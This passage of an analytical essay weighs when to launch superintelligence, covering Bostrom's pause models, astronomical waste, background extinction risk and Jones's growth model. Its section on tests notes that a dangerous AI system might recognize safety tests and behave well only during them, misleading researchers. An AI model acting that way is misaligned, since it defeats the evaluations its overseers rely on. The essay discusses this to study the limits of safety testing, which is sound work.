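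One reason to wait is that it keeps options open, since a launch can't be undone but a decision to wait another year can be reversed the next day. Reversing it won't help anyone who has died in the meantime, however. A pause is easiest to justify when researchers will learn something specific from it and the decision-maker knows how she will respond to what they find.

### Tests that a dangerous system might pass

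In Bostrom's model, a dangerous system can pass a test by luck, but it is unlikely to pass several in a row. A system with a 60% risk passes one test 40% of the time, and three in a row only 6% of the time. This assumes that each test is an independent chance to catch the problem. The assumption would fail if a system could recognize tests and behave well only during them, because it would then pass them all for the same reason.

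Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they ran. The cars would have kept passing more laboratory tests of the same kind. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring them on the road, where the software did not recognize a test.

Even a modest chance of this kind of failure limits how far passing tests can lower the estimated risk. In the earlier example, the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 60%. If Bostrom's test replaces the perfect one, each test is independent, and safety work makes no difference between tests, three passes lower the average risk from 30.5% to about 5%. But if there is a 20% chance that a dangerous system can recognize tests and pass every one, three passes lower the average risk only to 13%, and further passes can't bring it below 11%. To lower it more, researchers need a different kind of evidence,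 such as a way to inspect what the system is computing, or tests it can't distinguish from ordinary use.

That last kind is hard to arrange for superintelligence. Inspectors could safely drive a polluting car on a real road, but giving a superintelligence real power in order to see what it does would be close to launching it. Researchers can build realistic imitations, but a more capable system may be better at recognizing them. This weakens Bostrom's case for a late pause in particular, because the finished system is the most informative one to study but could also be the best at misleading researchers.

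A discovery of this kind would also change the meaning of earlier results. If researchers learned in the tenth month of a pause that a system could recognize their tests, they would have to discount its passes from the first nine months. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in their model by rejecting a common assumption that what people learn from scaling up is independent of what they learn from waiting. They reject it because new information can change how old signals are interpreted.

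Trusting a bad test can be worse than having no test. In the example with safety work, a decision-maker without a test would wait 6.6 years, and her plan would be worth 76. Suppose instead that she has a test she believes is perfect, but dangerous systems always pass it. She sees a pass, concludes that the risk is 1%, and launches at once. The true average risk is still 30.5%, so her plan is worth only 69.5.

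## What changes when future generations count

Bostrom's timing models count only people already alive, so the main reason to hurry is that they are dying. On the impersonal view, delay also means that some people who might have lived never do. If humanity could one day settle other star systems, every year of delay is a year in which nobody lives there. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculates that this delay loses an enormous number of potential lives, but he concludes that the loss gives almost no reason to hurry.

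### Lives lost per second

His example is the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

His larger estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. A computer powered by a star might carry out 10⁴² operations a second, and a brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. Delay would then lose about 10²⁹ lives a second. That figure depends on whether simulated people would have experiences, but the argument works as well with the smaller estimate. Bostrom leaves out the rest of the universe because another civilization is more likely to settle part of a larger region first.

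The missing lives are a loss of value only if they would have been worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, since a civilization able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide decent conditions. He also assumes that a person's welfare counts no less because many other people are happy or because she lives far in the future. He thinks these last two assumptions can be relaxed to some degree.

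### Why such a large loss matters so little

Extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay loses only the first part of it. That part is small, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays that anyone can realistically cause last for years or decades. So the argument up to this point, which seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible, gives a stronger reason to prevent extinction.

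Suppose the supercluster stays usable for a billion years and 10²³ people live there each century, for a total of 10³⁰ lives. A year's delay loses 10²¹ of them. One percentage point of extinction risk loses 10²⁸ on average, which is ten million times as many, so lowering the risk by one point justifies a delay of ten million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years", and the figure is somewhat higher if survival is uncertain. For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected number of future lives by 1.25%, enough to justify a delay of about 12 million years.

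The trade-off between delay and risk doesn't depend on how many people the future could hold. If each star supported only ten million people, a year's delay and a percentage point of risk would both lose a thousandth as many lives, so the ratio between them would stay the same. That ratio depends only on the share of the future that a year's delay loses. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should aim to minimize existential risk, even when that means delay.

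### Galaxies that move out of reach

Delay also reduces how much of the universe people could ever reach, a loss the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe*. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding ever faster, so even a light signal sent today could never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance.

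On a map that stretches with space, this limit moves inward by about one light-year each year. The radius is 16.5 billion light-years, and a sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the volume within reach shrinks by 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year, which Ord rounds to one in five billion. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second. A million years of delay would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a billion years would lose 20%. Slower ships would reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that the share lost each year is nearly the same at any speed of at least 2% of the speed of light.

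A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about one in five billion, and a gain of one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 50 million years. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that this relative loss is what matters, so the receding galaxies are no reason to hurry. His figure depends on the standard model of cosmology, which some evidence calls into question. But the yearly loss would have to be millions of times larger to matter much in deciding whether to pause for a few decades.

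Putting Ord's figure into the simplest timing model shows how far apart the two views are. The table assumes the risk is 20% today and safety work cuts it by 10% a year.

| Whose lives count | Share lost per year of delay | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, at the model's death rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| People alive now, at roughly the actual death rate | 0.8% | 6% | 11 years |
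| All future people, losing only galaxies | One part in five billion | About two in a billion | 175 years |

On the impersonal view, even someone who puts today's risk at 1% would wait 147 years. These waits assume that safety research keeps up the same pace throughout, which nobody expects over a century and a half, so they aren't forecasts. They also leave out the background risk, which limits a sensible delay far more than the loss of galaxies does.

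### What Bostrom already said about the living

In the last section of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers what follows if only the interests of particular people matter. His 2026 paper develops that answer, so it need not mean he has changed his mind, though readers who know him for the earlier paper may think so.

Bostrom starts with a view on which people have obligations both to those who exist now and to those who will exist later. In practice, the second group mostly doesn't affect the decision about when to launch. Any decision large enough to change the future also changes who has children and when, so different people are born. Nobody born after a launch would have existed without it, so the launch can't have made any of them better or worse off. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs, which already exist at launch and may become people.

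How bad extinction would be for people alive today depends on how long they could otherwise live. If none of them would live to see space settlement, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom considers this comparable to disasters such as world poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important without outweighing everything else. But he thinks some people alive today might live to see space settlement, and that putting the chance below about 1% would be overconfident. Those who did might gain billions of years of experience, with greatly expanded minds. People alive today would benefit only if humanity survived and they lived long enough themselves, so they would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

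That trade-off leads to the break-even risk of 97% and the short waits in the later models. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Bostrom still cites the earlier finding that very long delays can be best on the impersonal view. Both papers multiply the chance of success by what remains to be gained after the delay. Their conclusions about timing differ because old age kills people much faster than the expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach. In a preface, Bostrom says he may never get to the impersonal analysis he put off.

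### Could AI live in the future instead?

Matthew Barnett, who favors faster AI development, objects that this argument treats AI like an asteroid. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the galaxy empty, but an AI that did so could go on to settle it. If its successors had good lives, a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally would value those lives as much as human ones. Barnett concludes that the vast number of future lives at stake no longer decides the question, and that the effects on people alive today should get much more weight.

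He estimates that setting medicine back by a decade could contribute to around a billion premature deaths. That seems too high, since at 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die from all causes in ten years. But even the lower figure is an enormous loss, and he is right that a case for delay has to account for it.

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe partly supports Barnett, because it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. Under this definition, a takeover that killed every human would be an existential catastrophe only if it also destroyed most of the potential for a good future. That could easily happen, because the AI systems might have no experiences or might fill the galaxy with something of no value to anyone.

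Barnett's conclusion needs more than the claim that an AI civilization would probably have some value. If such a civilization would be 90% as good as a human one, a takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value instead of all of it, and cutting takeover risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of five million years instead of 50 million. Leaving aside people alive today, if a ten-year pause cut the risk from 20% to 7%, the galaxies lost by waiting would outweigh that gain only if an AI future were less than two millionths of a percent worse than a human one.

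Barnett therefore needs the stronger claim that people have no reason to expect an AI civilization to be worse than a human one, or no reason to expect a pause to improve it. He argues for something close to this, on the grounds that people might use the extra time to build their own prejudices into AI or to keep power for themselves. This is a good reason not to assume that a future under human control would be good. But it is much harder to believe that years of work on what AI systems value would make no difference on average, in either direction, and on the impersonal view even a tiny average difference is enough to decide the matter. Someone who finds it absurd that so small a difference could be decisive is objecting to the impersonal view itself, whether or not AI could replace us.

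### How good the future is, as well as whether it happens

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead accepts that the long future matters most but denies that preventing extinction must be the best way to improve it. He distinguishes speeding up development from changing its direction. Edison's invention of the light bulb mostly sped up development, because somebody else would soon have invented it if he had not. The writing of the US Constitution is an example of changing direction, because the men who wrote it could easily have written a different one, and it has been hard to change since.

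If humanity is likely to survive, a lasting change of this kind that makes the whole future 1% better is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. Beckstead thinks education, better political institutions and better science might produce many small lasting improvements, although he admits their effects are very hard to predict.

In a reply that Beckstead published with the essay, Bostrom points out that a future stuck in a very bad state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He adds that the concept is most useful if futures tend to be either very good or very bad, and that many civilizations that start well enough might end up close to the best possible outcome. He agrees that people would need a more complicated calculation if futures instead range evenly from poor to excellent.

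Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi take up the same question in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They reject the idea that nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, and argue that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if that were true. Forethought's summary, *Against Maxipok*, explains that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become permanent this century, and that people can still influence which ones do.

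This affects whether a pause is worthwhile. A ten-year pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 7% raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 93%. But on the impersonal view, it would do more harm than good if it also made the resulting future more than 14% worse, for instance because the governments enforcing it never gave up their new powers. A pause that led to better institutions could be worthwhile even if it made AI no safer. Extinction is still easier to judge, since most people can agree that it would be terrible, while agreeing on which of two surviving civilizations is 14% better would be much harder.

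### Do possible people have a claim to exist?

Many people reject the argument at an earlier step. Someone who is never conceived isn't deprived of anything, so it seems odd to call an empty galaxy a loss. In a talk on the subject, Beckstead assumes that the importance of the future grows roughly in line with the number of people expected to live in it, and he sets aside considerations of justice and duty. A critic can dispute either choice.

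If everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived a long and happy life, then on a strict person-affecting view nothing very bad would have happened. Most people would probably call it a catastrophe, which suggests that they care about more than the welfare of people already alive. But they may want humanity to continue without thinking that a future with a trillion times as many people would be a trillion times as good.

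The strict view also has odd implications for the past. If a ruler in 1300 had had an elixir with a 50% chance of giving everyone alive 1,400 more years and a 50% chance of killing them all, the reasoning of the go/no-go model implies that he should have served it, even though nobody born since would have lived if it had failed. A defender can reply that those people would never have existed to object, but few people alive today will find that satisfying.

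### Large numbers and small chances

Another objection applies to any rule that lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a large and certain one. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which a stranger demands a man's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However little the man believes the stranger, a large enough promise would make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

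The objection has some force here, because nobody knows whether people will ever settle a galaxy. But the chance of preventing a catastrophe need not be tiny. If a pause lowers the risk by several percentage points, only the size of the future is speculative, and the case for waiting holds even if that future isn't very large.

| Assumption about the future | Share lost per year of delay | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point |
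|---|---|---|
| Only the expansion of space reduces it | One in five billion | 50 million years |
| It lasts a billion years | One in a billion | 10 million years |
| It lasts a million years | One in a million | 10,000 years |
| It lasts 10,000 years | One in 10,000 | 100 years |
| It lasts indefinitely, with 1% discounting | 1% | 1 year |

The results in the third and fourth rows hold even if no one leaves Earth. A person who expects humanity to last only another 10,000 years should still accept a century's delay to remove one percentage point of risk, if she gives all those years equal weight. In the last row, a discount rate that economists would consider low makes the person impatient again. Bostrom says that some discounting would not change his conclusion, but delays of thousands of years are worthwhile only if the rate is very close to zero.

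Small chances are a more serious problem for the 175-year wait. Near its end, each extra year of delay would remove a risk of less than one in a billion. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new technology that precisely.

### What a small weight does to the 97%

Someone can reject both extremes and count future people for something, but for less than the living. Let *W* be the value she gives to the rest of humanity's future, expressed in years of life per person now alive. If humanity would have that future without a launch as well as after a successful one, launching is better than never launching when

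(1 − *p*)(1,400 + *W*) > 40 + *W*

which is the same as

*p* < 1,360/(1,400 + *W*)

If *W* is zero, this gives the familiar 97%. If instead ten billion people would be living on Earth at any given time for the next million years, that comes to 1.25 million future years of life for each person alive today.

| Weight of a future person's year, compared with a living person's | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
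| None | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| Equal | 0.1% |

A person who cares a hundred times as much about the living as about future people would therefore refuse an 18% risk, the average in the 2024 survey of AI researchers. With Bostrom's supercluster in place of Earth, even a weight of one in a trillion on future people would lower the break-even risk to about one in nine million. This is why critics complain that the argument gives living people almost no weight. Someone who agrees can cap *W*, so that humanity's survival has a large but limited value.

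The table also assumes that humanity would do just as well without superintelligence, except that people now alive would live shorter lives. If humanity would achieve only a tenth of its potential without superintelligence, then on the impersonal view never launching loses nine-tenths of the future, and the break-even risk rises to about 90%. Counting future people therefore doesn't always make launching look worse than a permanent ban. Someone could prefer launching at an 80% risk to a permanent ban and still want to wait a century to lower the risk to 79%.

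### When one is unsure which view is right

Many people are unsure how much future people matter but still have to act. They could weight the value each view assigns to an option by how likely they think that view is to be correct. If both views measure value in the same units, which is disputed, a 1% credence in the impersonal view works much like a 1% weight on future people, and large future populations dominate the calculation again.

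Bostrom has suggested a different approach, a "moral parliament" in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its credibility and the delegates bargain. A view on which more lives are at stake would not get extra votes for that reason. In his reply to Beckstead, he also proposes that people with different views might share the goal of creating a civilization that can be trusted to settle such questions well, or to find fair compromises where it can't. Extinction would make that goal impossible, and so might a launch or a ban that made one group's values permanent.

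Delegates representing people alive today and those representing future generations might easily agree on a launch date. If a 20% risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, people alive today should wait about eleven years for their own sake, given the actual death rate. That wait would remove more than two-thirds of the risk.

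## The risks that continue while AI is delayed

On the impersonal view, the simplest timing model gave a wait of 175 years, but it left out the background risk from war, engineered disease and asteroids. If this risk were a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand.

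If the risk never fell, an indefinite ban on superintelligence would eventually end in extinction. A launch would give humanity a better chance of a long future if the probability of catastrophe were below 100% and a successful launch made humanity safer afterwards. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could do that by helping governments avoid wars, countering new biological weapons and predicting the consequences of large decisions.

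The break-even risk depends on how much safer. At a constant yearly risk of *h*₀, humanity lasts 1/*h*₀ years on average. If a successful launch lowers that risk to *h*₁, launching lengthens the average future when

*p* < 1 − *h*₁/*h*₀

This is the go/no-go formula applied to humanity instead of a person. If a launch cuts the background risk to a tenth, the break-even risk is 90%. If it halves the background risk, the break-even risk is 50%, and if it leaves the background risk unchanged, launching doesn't lengthen humanity's future.

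The background risk might also fall without superintelligence. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year, and better vaccines, early warning systems and arms control cut it by 1% of its current level each year. Humanity would then have about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely under a permanent ban. Launching a superintelligence that removed all other danger would be worthwhile only if the launch itself carried a risk below about 10%. If the background risk fell by just 0.1% of its current level each year, this break-even risk would be 63%. An indefinite ban therefore leaves humanity some chance of lasting survival if other measures can make the world much safer.

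### Binder's model

Damon Binder's timing model (2021) assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk, and asks how long to wait for a safer one. If the launch comes after *t* years, the chance that humanity gets a long future is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

Here *h* is the yearly background risk. The first factor is the chance that humanity survives the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then succeeds. The best date comes when another year would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as the background risk lowers the chance of surviving to see it:

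−*p*′(*t*)/(1 − *p*(*t*)) = *h*

If *p* falls at a continuous rate *r*, as in Bostrom's model, the condition becomes *rp* = *h*(1 − *p*). Solving it gives the risk at the best launch date and the best wait:

*p** = *h*/(*h* + *r*)

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*)/*h*]

The table applies these formulas to a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Background risk per year | Risk at launch | Best wait | Chance of a long future if launched today | Chance with the best wait |
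|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 80% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 80% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years | 80% | 99% |

With the same starting risk and the same pace of safety work, Bostrom's person-affecting model gives a wait of 0.7 years, or about eight months. The formulas are nearly identical, but Bostrom's uses an individual death rate of 2.5% a year where Binder's uses the background risk of human extinction. At a background risk of 0.1%, a person in these models is 25 times as likely to die in a given year as humanity is to die out. If the background risk were also 2.5%, Binder's formula would give a wait of about five months. The other three months arise because Bostrom counts the years people live while they wait, whereas Binder counts only whether humanity gets its long future.

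Someone who takes the impersonal view would have to be very pessimistic about background risk to launch as soon as Bostrom's individuals would. She would have to put that risk at 2.6% a year or more to launch at once with a 20% risk of catastrophe from AI. At 2.6% a year, humanity would have a 7% chance of getting through the next century.

Binder's model also limits how long anyone should wait, however promising the research. Even perfect safety work could raise the chance of a successful launch only from 80% to 100%, so a wait is not worthwhile if humanity has more than a 20% chance of dying out during it. The longest worthwhile wait is therefore about 22 years if the background risk is 1% a year, and about 223 years if it is 0.1%.

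The best wait is also shorter if the background risk rises over time, as Bostrom expects it to. In the example, the best wait is 36 years if the risk stays at 0.05% a year, but 22 years if it starts at that level and doubles every decade.

A government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it sees a 1% chance each year that a war will destroy it, it will want to launch AI once the risk of catastrophe from launching falls to 8.7%, even if humanity faces a background risk of only 0.1% a year and would do better to wait until the launch risk falls to 0.9%. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore do harm, because it might make AI safe enough to tempt such a government but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 6% and the government launches at once. Without the technique, it would have waited three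 years and launched at a higher risk, 8.7%. So the technique does harm only if someone would have stopped the government during those three years, for instance through an agreement to wait.

### How large is the background risk?

The best-supported estimate covers only natural disasters. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, cited in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), used the record of past catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive to put humanity's natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. If that were the whole background risk, the best wait in the example would be at least 93 years.

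Older human-caused risks seem to add little to the danger of delaying AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the estimate in Ord's *The Precipice* that nuclear war has a one in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or about 0.001% a year. It estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1% and add only 0.0001% of natural risk. Including nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage doesn't change the conclusion that delay would lower total risk.

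Ord worries much more about newer dangers. He puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, which includes one in ten for AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics. If the risks are independent, removing AI leaves a risk of about 7% for the century, or 0.08% a year. At that rate, the best wait is about 31 years. Most of this background risk comes from technologies that hardly exist yet or that nobody has thought of.

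Many published risk estimates include the risk from AI, so they can't be used as *h*. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, cites Ord's estimate of one in six and a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes, where the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. He rounds both to 20% a century. Someone who used that 20% as the background risk would count the danger from AI twice and launch about ten years too early.

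Expert estimates have not become much better grounded since. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, still relies on Ord's one in six estimate and on surveys with similar results. Leigh warns that people can't calculate such probabilities the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire.

Humanity's survival so far is strong evidence that the risk from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts is low, but it is weak evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons. Humanity could not plausibly have survived hundreds of thousands of years of natural risk at 0.1% a year. But it has lived with nuclear weapons for only about eighty years. It would have had a 92% chance of surviving that period at a risk of 0.1% a year, and a 45% chance at 1% a year, so its survival favors the lower figure by only about two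 to one. The evidence may be weaker still, because nobody would be here to record the other outcome. For engineered pandemics, there is hardly any historical record.

This uncertainty favors a shorter wait. Someone who thinks the background risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year should wait about 15 years. That is much closer to the 8 years that suit the higher risk than to the 51 that suit the lower one, because the average of the two risks matters most over such a short wait, and the higher risk accounts for nearly all of that average.

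### Growing out of danger

Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Ord have described the present as a *time of perils*, a period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet learned to be safe. If they are right, the background risk is temporary, and the total danger depends on how long the period lasts.

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, gives an economic reason to expect risk to rise and then fall. In his model, researchers can work on technologies that increase either consumption or safety. A poor society mostly wants more consumption. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they move more effort into safety. Safety is thus a *luxury good*, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Economists call this rise and fall in risk a Kuznets curve, and have found a similar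 pattern in some kinds of pollution.

Faster growth can lower the total risk even while it raises the yearly risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that people face fewer dangerous years if they get rich sooner and prioritize safety sooner. A *Book Review* of Aschenbrenner's paper gives an example in which the yearly chance of nuclear war stays at 0.2% without growth. With growth, it rises to 0.8% for a while and then drops to 0.05%. If the dangerous period lasts 20 years, growth is riskier over the first century, but over a thousand years the chance of avoiding war is 52% with growth and 14% without it.

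In an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) warned that humanity may be unable to avoid catastrophe if larger economies create much more danger and research quickly becomes less productive.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that part of the argument needs no assumption about wealth. They first suppose that the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative risk is then the sum of each level's yearly risk multiplied by the years spent at that level. It converts into a chance of catastrophe the same way Gan's cumulative hazard does.

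For example, suppose humanity's technology carries a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe for 50 years and a 0.5% yearly risk for the next 50, and then becomes safe. The cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3, which gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. Developing everything twice as fast would bring the riskier stage sooner but halve the time spent at each stage, so the chance would fall to 14%. Halting for 50 years at the first stage would raise it from 26% to 30%, and halting there permanently would make catastrophe eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the danger of delay with a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

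If advanced technology never became safe, the cumulative risk would be infinite and survival would be impossible at any speed of progress. Faster progress therefore couldn't make survival less likely. In this version of the model, speeding up either helps or makes no difference.

They then add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. She allows people to use a share *x* of the available technology *A*, so consumption is *Ax*, and the yearly risk is

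δ = *cA*^α*x*^β

Here *c* sets the overall level of risk, α measures how much technology raises it, and β measures how much restraint lowers it. The model requires β to be larger than both α and 1. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people use all of it, the yearly risk also doubles. If they use only half, they consume as much as before and the risk falls to half its original level. In this model, better technology is always more dangerous at full use, but it also lets people be safer without becoming poorer.

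The planner takes that option if extra consumption loses its value to people quickly enough. She then cuts the risk fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving indefinitely. She may become more careful before any growth occurs, because a better future gives her more to protect.

### When AI is itself the dangerous step

So far, the danger in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has been a state risk. They also consider step risk, which comes with each new experiment. Under step risk, going faster brings the experiments closer together but doesn't change the chance of surviving them all. Stopping before the most dangerous experiment avoids its risk.

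Gan applies the same accounting to an AI lab. If a limit on research stretches his 18-month scenario to 30 months and safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab takes all the same dangerous steps but spends longer operating powerful models.

The launch of superintelligence is also mostly a step risk, but safety work can reduce it beforehand. If launching now carried a 20% risk, that risk fell by a tenth of its value each year, and the background risk were 0.1% a year, then launching in 10 years instead of 20 would avoid about one percentage point of background risk but raise the launch risk from 2.4% to 7%. Faster progress would be better only if it sped up safety work nearly as much as it sped up AI.

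Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. In one of their examples, only the dangerous technology speeds up, while safety measures improve at the same pace as before. This turns a finite cumulative risk into an infinite one, so survival becomes impossible. AI could easily follow this pattern if laws, institutions and human understanding of the systems improve more slowly than the systems themselves.

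Speed can also make each step more dangerous, for example because people have less time to learn from one experiment before they start the next. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, faster growth increases the risk from the steps if the danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, but the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as any state risk remains.

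A growth rate above zero can still be very slow. Suppose that at today's speed humanity would accumulate a background risk of 0.1 and a step risk of 0.4 before reaching safety, and that halving the speed would double the background risk and halve the step risk. The safest speed is then half of today's. If the background risk is only 0.01, the safest speed is about a sixth of today's, and slowing to that speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 34% to 12%.

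2PM nonetheless concludes that leaders should speed up, and that a pause "merely increases exposure time." That confuses a pause with a permanent halt. A background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years, so on the impersonal view a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from the launch by more than one percentage point.

A pause on superintelligence also doesn't have to stop all growth. People could keep developing vaccines, sensors and narrower AI tools, some of which would lower the background risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that promoting protective technologies while holding back dangerous ones may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all technological development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that a few years of this approach could be valuable if transformative AI is close.

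Another weakness is that the planner in these models acts for everyone. Commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's online summary of the 2019 draft, Carl Shulman objected that no single government sets the world's policy on risk. Leigh's lecture for the Australian Treasury gives reasons to expect too little safety without a single planner. Companies profit from more capable technology, but much of the benefit of making it safe goes to their rivals and to people not yet born. Growing wealth would make each company value safety more, but each might still leave the work to others.

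### Does the danger ever end?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will end. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's work for the Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that it will. But Aschenbrenner's early model makes risk depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology. A rich society could consume less and still know how to make a deadly virus.

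Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model answers this criticism. In it, technology itself raises the yearly risk, but wealth can still lower it because people choose how much of the technology to use. The danger could therefore end if β is larger than α, which means the effect of restraint on risk must remain stronger than the effect of technology's growing power. They assume this without measuring it.

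The risk would also have to fall to an average of about one in 1.4 million a year for humanity to have an even chance of lasting another million years. That is more than a thousand times lower than 0.1%, and below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit on natural risk alone.

If Thorstad is right, preventing a catastrophe this century is worth much less than people who care about the long future usually think. At a constant risk of 20% a century, humanity would complete four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. At 1% a century, the average would be 99, and removing this century's risk would also add only one.

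The argument for accepting enormous delays fails if a background risk continues after a successful launch. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average. Reducing the risk of catastrophe at launch by one percentage point would add ten years to that average, which can't justify a delay of ten million years.

But the argument for launching to escape the background risk fails too. If superintelligence makes people no safer from other dangers, it has to improve their lives in some other way to be worth any risk. Suppose it makes life twice as good, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait on the impersonal view is then 36 years, compared with 29 if a launch ended the background risk. If Thorstad's doubt is right, the best wait is therefore longer, because delay loses less.

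A lasting background risk also brings the impersonal view closer to the person-affecting one. If the risk stays at 0.1% a year, people who could otherwise live 1,400 years with better medicine would live about 580 on average. With ten billion people living at any one time, the eight billion alive today would then account for nearly half of all the years of life humanity could expect after a successful launch, compared with almost none in Bostrom's supercluster scenario.

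## Economic growth against the risk of extinction

In Bostrom's models, the gain from a successful launch is mainly extra years of life. AI could also make people much richer, and economists have asked how large a risk of extinction that wealth would justify. Their answers depend heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) starts with an AI that people can switch on and off. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate *g*, and the AI has a yearly chance *d* of killing everyone. Once people switch it off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. The only choice is *T*, the number of years to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so consumption rises by a factor of e^(*gT*)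 and humanity survives with probability e^(−*dT*).

### What a year of life is worth

To compare extra consumption with a chance of death, Jones expresses the value of a year of life in years of consumption. If *u*(*c*) is the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a year in which she consumes *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is what one more dollar would add to it, this value is

*v* = *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*))

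The fraction is usually greater than one. A person's first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter, so they matter far more to her than her last few thousand, but the denominator gives every dollar the same value as the last.

Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as *d* × *v* is less than *g*. If *v* is 6 and the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of consumption. A growth rate of 10% more than makes up for it. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need the extra money less. The best time to stop is when

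*v* = *g*/*d*

Jones gets his starting value of 6 from the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from the small risks that people take for money or pay to avoid. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra one in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000, together they receive $10 million for one expected death, although none of them would accept certain death for that sum. Jones uses $10 million for a forty-year-old American with 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average annual consumption of $40,000.

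### Forty years or four and a half

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, *g*/*d* is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on the shape of *u*. Jones uses a standard family of curves,

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where *c* is now a multiple of today's average consumption. The constant *ū* makes *v* equal 6 today, and the curvature γ determines how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the last term becomes the logarithm of *c*, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

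With logarithmic utility, *v* = 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen about 55-fold (ln *c* = 4). At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. Humanity's chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society would accept about a one in three chance of extinction.

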